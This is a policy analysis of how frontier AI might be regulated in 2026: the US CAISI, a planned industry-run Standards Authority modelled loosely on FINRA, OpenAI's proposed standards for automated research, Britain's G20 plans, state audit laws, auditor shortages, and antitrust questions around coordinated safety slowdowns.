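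In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI can publish guidance without waiting for other countries to vote, but its position is weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reports that Chris Fall left in July 2026 without a permanent successor. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, writes that CAISI was believed to have lost influence in a struggle over which agencies should lead on AI.

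The table compares these timescales with the sixteen-week model generation used in earlier examples.

| Document | Time to write or revise | Model generations in that time | Progress at the old rate if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical ISO standard | 3 years | almost 10 | 6 years |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from first public consultation to publication in January 2023 | 18 months | almost 5 | 3 years |
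| Tests that a new body revises every quarter | 3 months | less than 1 | 6 months |

Delay harms performance standards most. A rule that developers must calculate loss per character instead of per token would be as useful in 2029 as now, but a benchmark score chosen today as the limit for an unsupervised research agent would probably be obsolete before anyone published it. It therefore makes sense for slow bodies to settle definitions and procedures and for a faster one to choose the numbers. But faster bodies save time mainly by skipping the consultation and voting that make other people willing to accept the result.

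### The companies' own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a faster body themselves. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed the idea in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He described an American body that would test frontier models under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and open-source developers. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually it would write tests that developers had never seen, so that they could not train their models to pass.

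The White House was soon considering a similar plan for an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan stalled, which 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The article adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

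Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to set up a standards body without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, reports that the body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. As 李 describes the plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to do all the necessary testing, but nobody has settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

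### Where FINRA gets its power

Hassabis and the three companies use the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists FINRA's work as writing and enforcing rules, watching the markets for manipulation, licensing professionals and resolving disputes.

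FINRA can do all this because of a law Congress passed in 1938. Almost every firm that trades securities with the American public has to belong to an association registered under that law, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them. It also hears appeals against FINRA's punishments and can revoke its registration.

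| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law | Voluntary, then required for the US market | Not settled |
| Government overseer | SEC | A federal agency | None |
| Inspection | Examines members' records | Tests models | Under discussion |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Eventually, no deployment in the US | Not set out |

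So far, the planned authority resembles FINRA mainly in its funding and its rule-writing. A developer that disliked a ruling could apparently leave and carry on as before. Contracts could partly solve this. Leaving would have consequences if members had agreed in writing to pay a fixed penalty for breaking a rule, or if cloud companies and insurers refused to deal with developers that left. Nobody has reported plans for either.

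Even with its legal powers, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label.

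A review 30 days before release is also a poor fit for self-improving AI because, like a gate at public release, it comes too late to deal with automated research. FINRA can take away brokers' access to the customers they need to make money, but a developer can gain a great deal from a model it never sells.

### Standards for automated research

OpenAI made a proposal in September 2026 that deals with this work more directly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three subjects for new international standards:

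- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much autonomous research takes place inside a company
- how people should oversee automated research, including which processes should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

CAISI and national industry bodies would lead the work with the safety institutes of countries including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. OpenAI says that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to write them into law.

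The list is well chosen because the first subject is mostly measurement and the second mostly process, and standards for both go out of date slowly. A common measure of autonomous research would also let people compare figures such as Anthropic's statement that Claude led 26 per cent of its research in August. But the list does not include a level of autonomous research at which a company would have to slow down. Lehane, writing for OpenAI twelve days earlier, had asked for shared standards on that, so the omission is a retreat, or at least a postponement of the hardest part.

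The Appia Foundation has the narrower aim of turning existing international standards into criteria that an outside assessor can apply. OpenAI helped to found it, and it is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit best known for supporting open-source software. If a standard requires a company to "assess risks regularly", for example, Appia could specify which documents an assessor should ask for and how recent they must be. This could make certificates from different countries easier to compare, but Appia's specifications will be no more demanding than the standards they are based on.

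Britain's AISI hopes that the controls it is working out with developers will inform formal standards. Trying controls before writing them into a standard has an advantage, since a committee that standardises an untested control may discover too late that it doesn't work. It also gives the developers who agree to take part a large influence on what the standard contains. The timetable has become tighter, because the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) commits AISI to publishing details of new international standards for discussion before the G20, a group of large economies, meets in Miami.

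### What governments have offered

On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. A standard based on that call would have to specify what to oversee, who may inspect it and what happens if inspectors find a problem. Britain wants to lead some of that work when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker.

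Burnham wants a four-part agreement that he calls the Manchester Compact. Under it, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

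Standards could support the first three parts. "Step in", for instance, could become a performance standard that gives a company five minutes to halt every agent working on its next model, and an unannounced drill would test whether it can. The fourth is an aim that nobody could certify. The announcement doesn't say what would happen to a country or company that signed and then fell short.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Both are G20 members, which makes the group a sensible place to seek an agreement. Their membership also makes a strong text harder to get, because the G20 works by consensus, and its agreements are not legally binding.

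OpenAI's proposal mentions aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards but keep their national authority. In banking, the G20 has endorsed the Basel rules, which set how much capital banks must hold against losses. No international body can fine a bank under these rules. Each country must write them into its own law, which is slow. Regulators agreed on the latest package in December 2017, and the EU began to apply most of it in January 2025.

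Aviation has a stronger means of enforcement. Under a 1944 treaty, countries must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates, but only if the certificates meet international minimum standards. If a country's inspectors are lax, other countries can ban its airlines from their airports. Governments could likewise bar AI models that lack a recognised certificate. That would put pressure on companies that sell abroad, but much less on a company that uses a model only for its own research. Kahn makes a similar point about a government that builds a powerful model for its army and does not want to sell it.

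### Who will do the auditing

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, almost five model generations after the signing if each generation lasts sixteen weeks. At that pace, a developer could release and replace three models between audits. Annual audits are therefore better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures than to judging whether a particular model is safe.

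CIO Dive reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditing AI. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. A press release from the California State Senate describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January, so developers can choose not to be assessed.

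California's main AI law, SB 53, trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies power to verify what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents this approach as a way out of a dilemma much like Collingridge's, between acting too early and acting too late. It recommends that California decide how detailed companies' published frameworks must be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. It also recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

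Unlike a voluntary standard, SB 53 carries penalties. It also requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law every year, taking account of international standards (California Governor's Office, 2025). A good standard from ISO or AISI could therefore be written into binding law without a new treaty, though legislators would still have to act on the recommendation.

All of these schemes need auditors, and few people are qualified. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, because so much of the expertise is now inside companies. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. An audit covering four questions of that size at each of five companies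 would take 550 person-weeks, or about 12 people working for a year. Repeating it for every model generation would take about 40 people.

Forty people is a small number for a government, but few people know the work, have no stake in the companies and will accept an auditor's pay. The planned Standards Authority has considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers. Christiano is on the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advises CAISI. One member of the Carnegie group has since joined Anthropic, one of the group's outside advisers has joined OpenAI, and another member has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. A strict rule against such connections has a drawback too, since it shrinks the pool of candidates. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic.

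Britain is trying to increase the number of people who can audit AI systems. In June the government and BCS, the professional body for computing, launched a consortium on AI assurance (checking AI systems), according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). But the consortium is meant to build trust in AI generally, and a person who can audit a hospital's diagnostic software may not understand a frontier developer's training code.

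Auditors also need access, which companies now grant at their discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Even an excellent auditor therefore sees only what the company chooses to show. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes to change this by law. Large developers would pay for an independent audit every year, and CAISI would certify outside assessors, who would regularly review internal deployment and progress towards self-improvement. CAISI would also test the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead with the release.

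In a critique, the Institute for Security and Technology objects that most of this depends on methods and institutions that do not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure self-improvement and no set of certified assessors. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before these were in place, Illinois's audits could end years before anyone was ready to replace them. The institute adds that a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private assessment industry, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover. The estimate of 40 people supports this, provided the government can hire them.

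### The argument over self-regulation

The argument for letting companies write the rules is that they understand their systems better than anyone, can afford the computing that large tests need, and do not have to wait for Congress. Nuclear power offers a good precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and grades it. Utilities take the grades seriously, partly because a bad one can raise their insurance costs and because they know an accident at one plant could close all the others. But a government regulator with the power to shut plants backs the institute, and the AI companies' plan has no equivalent.

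Many critics think the conflict of interest is too great. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told a trade publication that "self-regulation is not viable". The technology analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's proposal self-serving. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The conflict is especially strong in the plan to accredit auditors, because the companies would pay for the body that decides who may audit them.

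Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He expects the rules to be too hard on other companies, whereas Henein and Levy expect them to be too easy on the founders. Both could happen if the authority adopted procedures that its founders already follow and smaller companies can't afford. A compliance department costing $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 10 per cent at one with sales of $200 million. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, which answers much of Gomez's objection, but the authority would decide where the frontier lies.

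The companies reply that they are not asking for self-regulation alone. Lehane writes that industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules, and OpenAI has backed the Illinois law and both California bills on auditors. Hassabis also wants testing to become compulsory. Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a precise plan for making the scheme mandatory.

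His condition seems right, because a voluntary body can weaken the demand for a compulsory one. Legislators may move on to other issues if they are told that the industry has the problem in hand. The same three companies were among the founders of an earlier safety group, the Frontier Model Forum. One person who had worked with it said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation. The founders could address this suspicion by committing in the authority's charter to close it after a set date unless a government has taken over its supervision.

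Dependence on company funding is easier to deal with. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that only neutral sources should pay for writing the standards, while companies pay for shared testing equipment that any evaluator can use. Another option is a compulsory levy, which companies could not threaten to withhold. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress moved the supervision of auditors from the accounting profession to a new board and required all companies with publicly traded shares to fund it.

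### Antitrust and safety talks

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could plausibly be one.

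The subscribers first have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint describing only similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Several executives praising the same idea may be only similar behaviour. A joint authority with minutes and a charter would make an agreement much easier to prove.

A standard's legal risk depends largely on whether it defines a measurement or restricts products. Competitors often agree on measurements, and a common formula for loss would not restrict anyone's products, but an agreement not to train a model below a certain loss would. A safety justification might not protect such an agreement. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful.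 Gomez's complaint also has a precedent. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the American electrical code, and the Court found that antitrust law applied to what they had done.

FINRA's link to the government gives it some protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that stock exchanges could fix commissions without breaking that law, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. The planned Standards Authority gives up federal oversight, so it loses any claim to similar treatment. Hassabis suggested that the body he proposed might one day coordinate a slowdown, which is when the companies would most need the protection.

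Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. OpenAI's blueprint asks Congress for "legal certainty" so that developers can share information about threats, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

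Guidance has worked before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidance saying that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar statement would probably be enough for exchanging incident reports and test methods, whereas an exemption might also protect agreements that have little to do with safety. But guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, and the September suit came from customers, who could have sued whatever the regulators had said. Companies that want to agree on when to slow down would need a law that protects the agreement, or one that sets the limit itself so that no agreement is needed.
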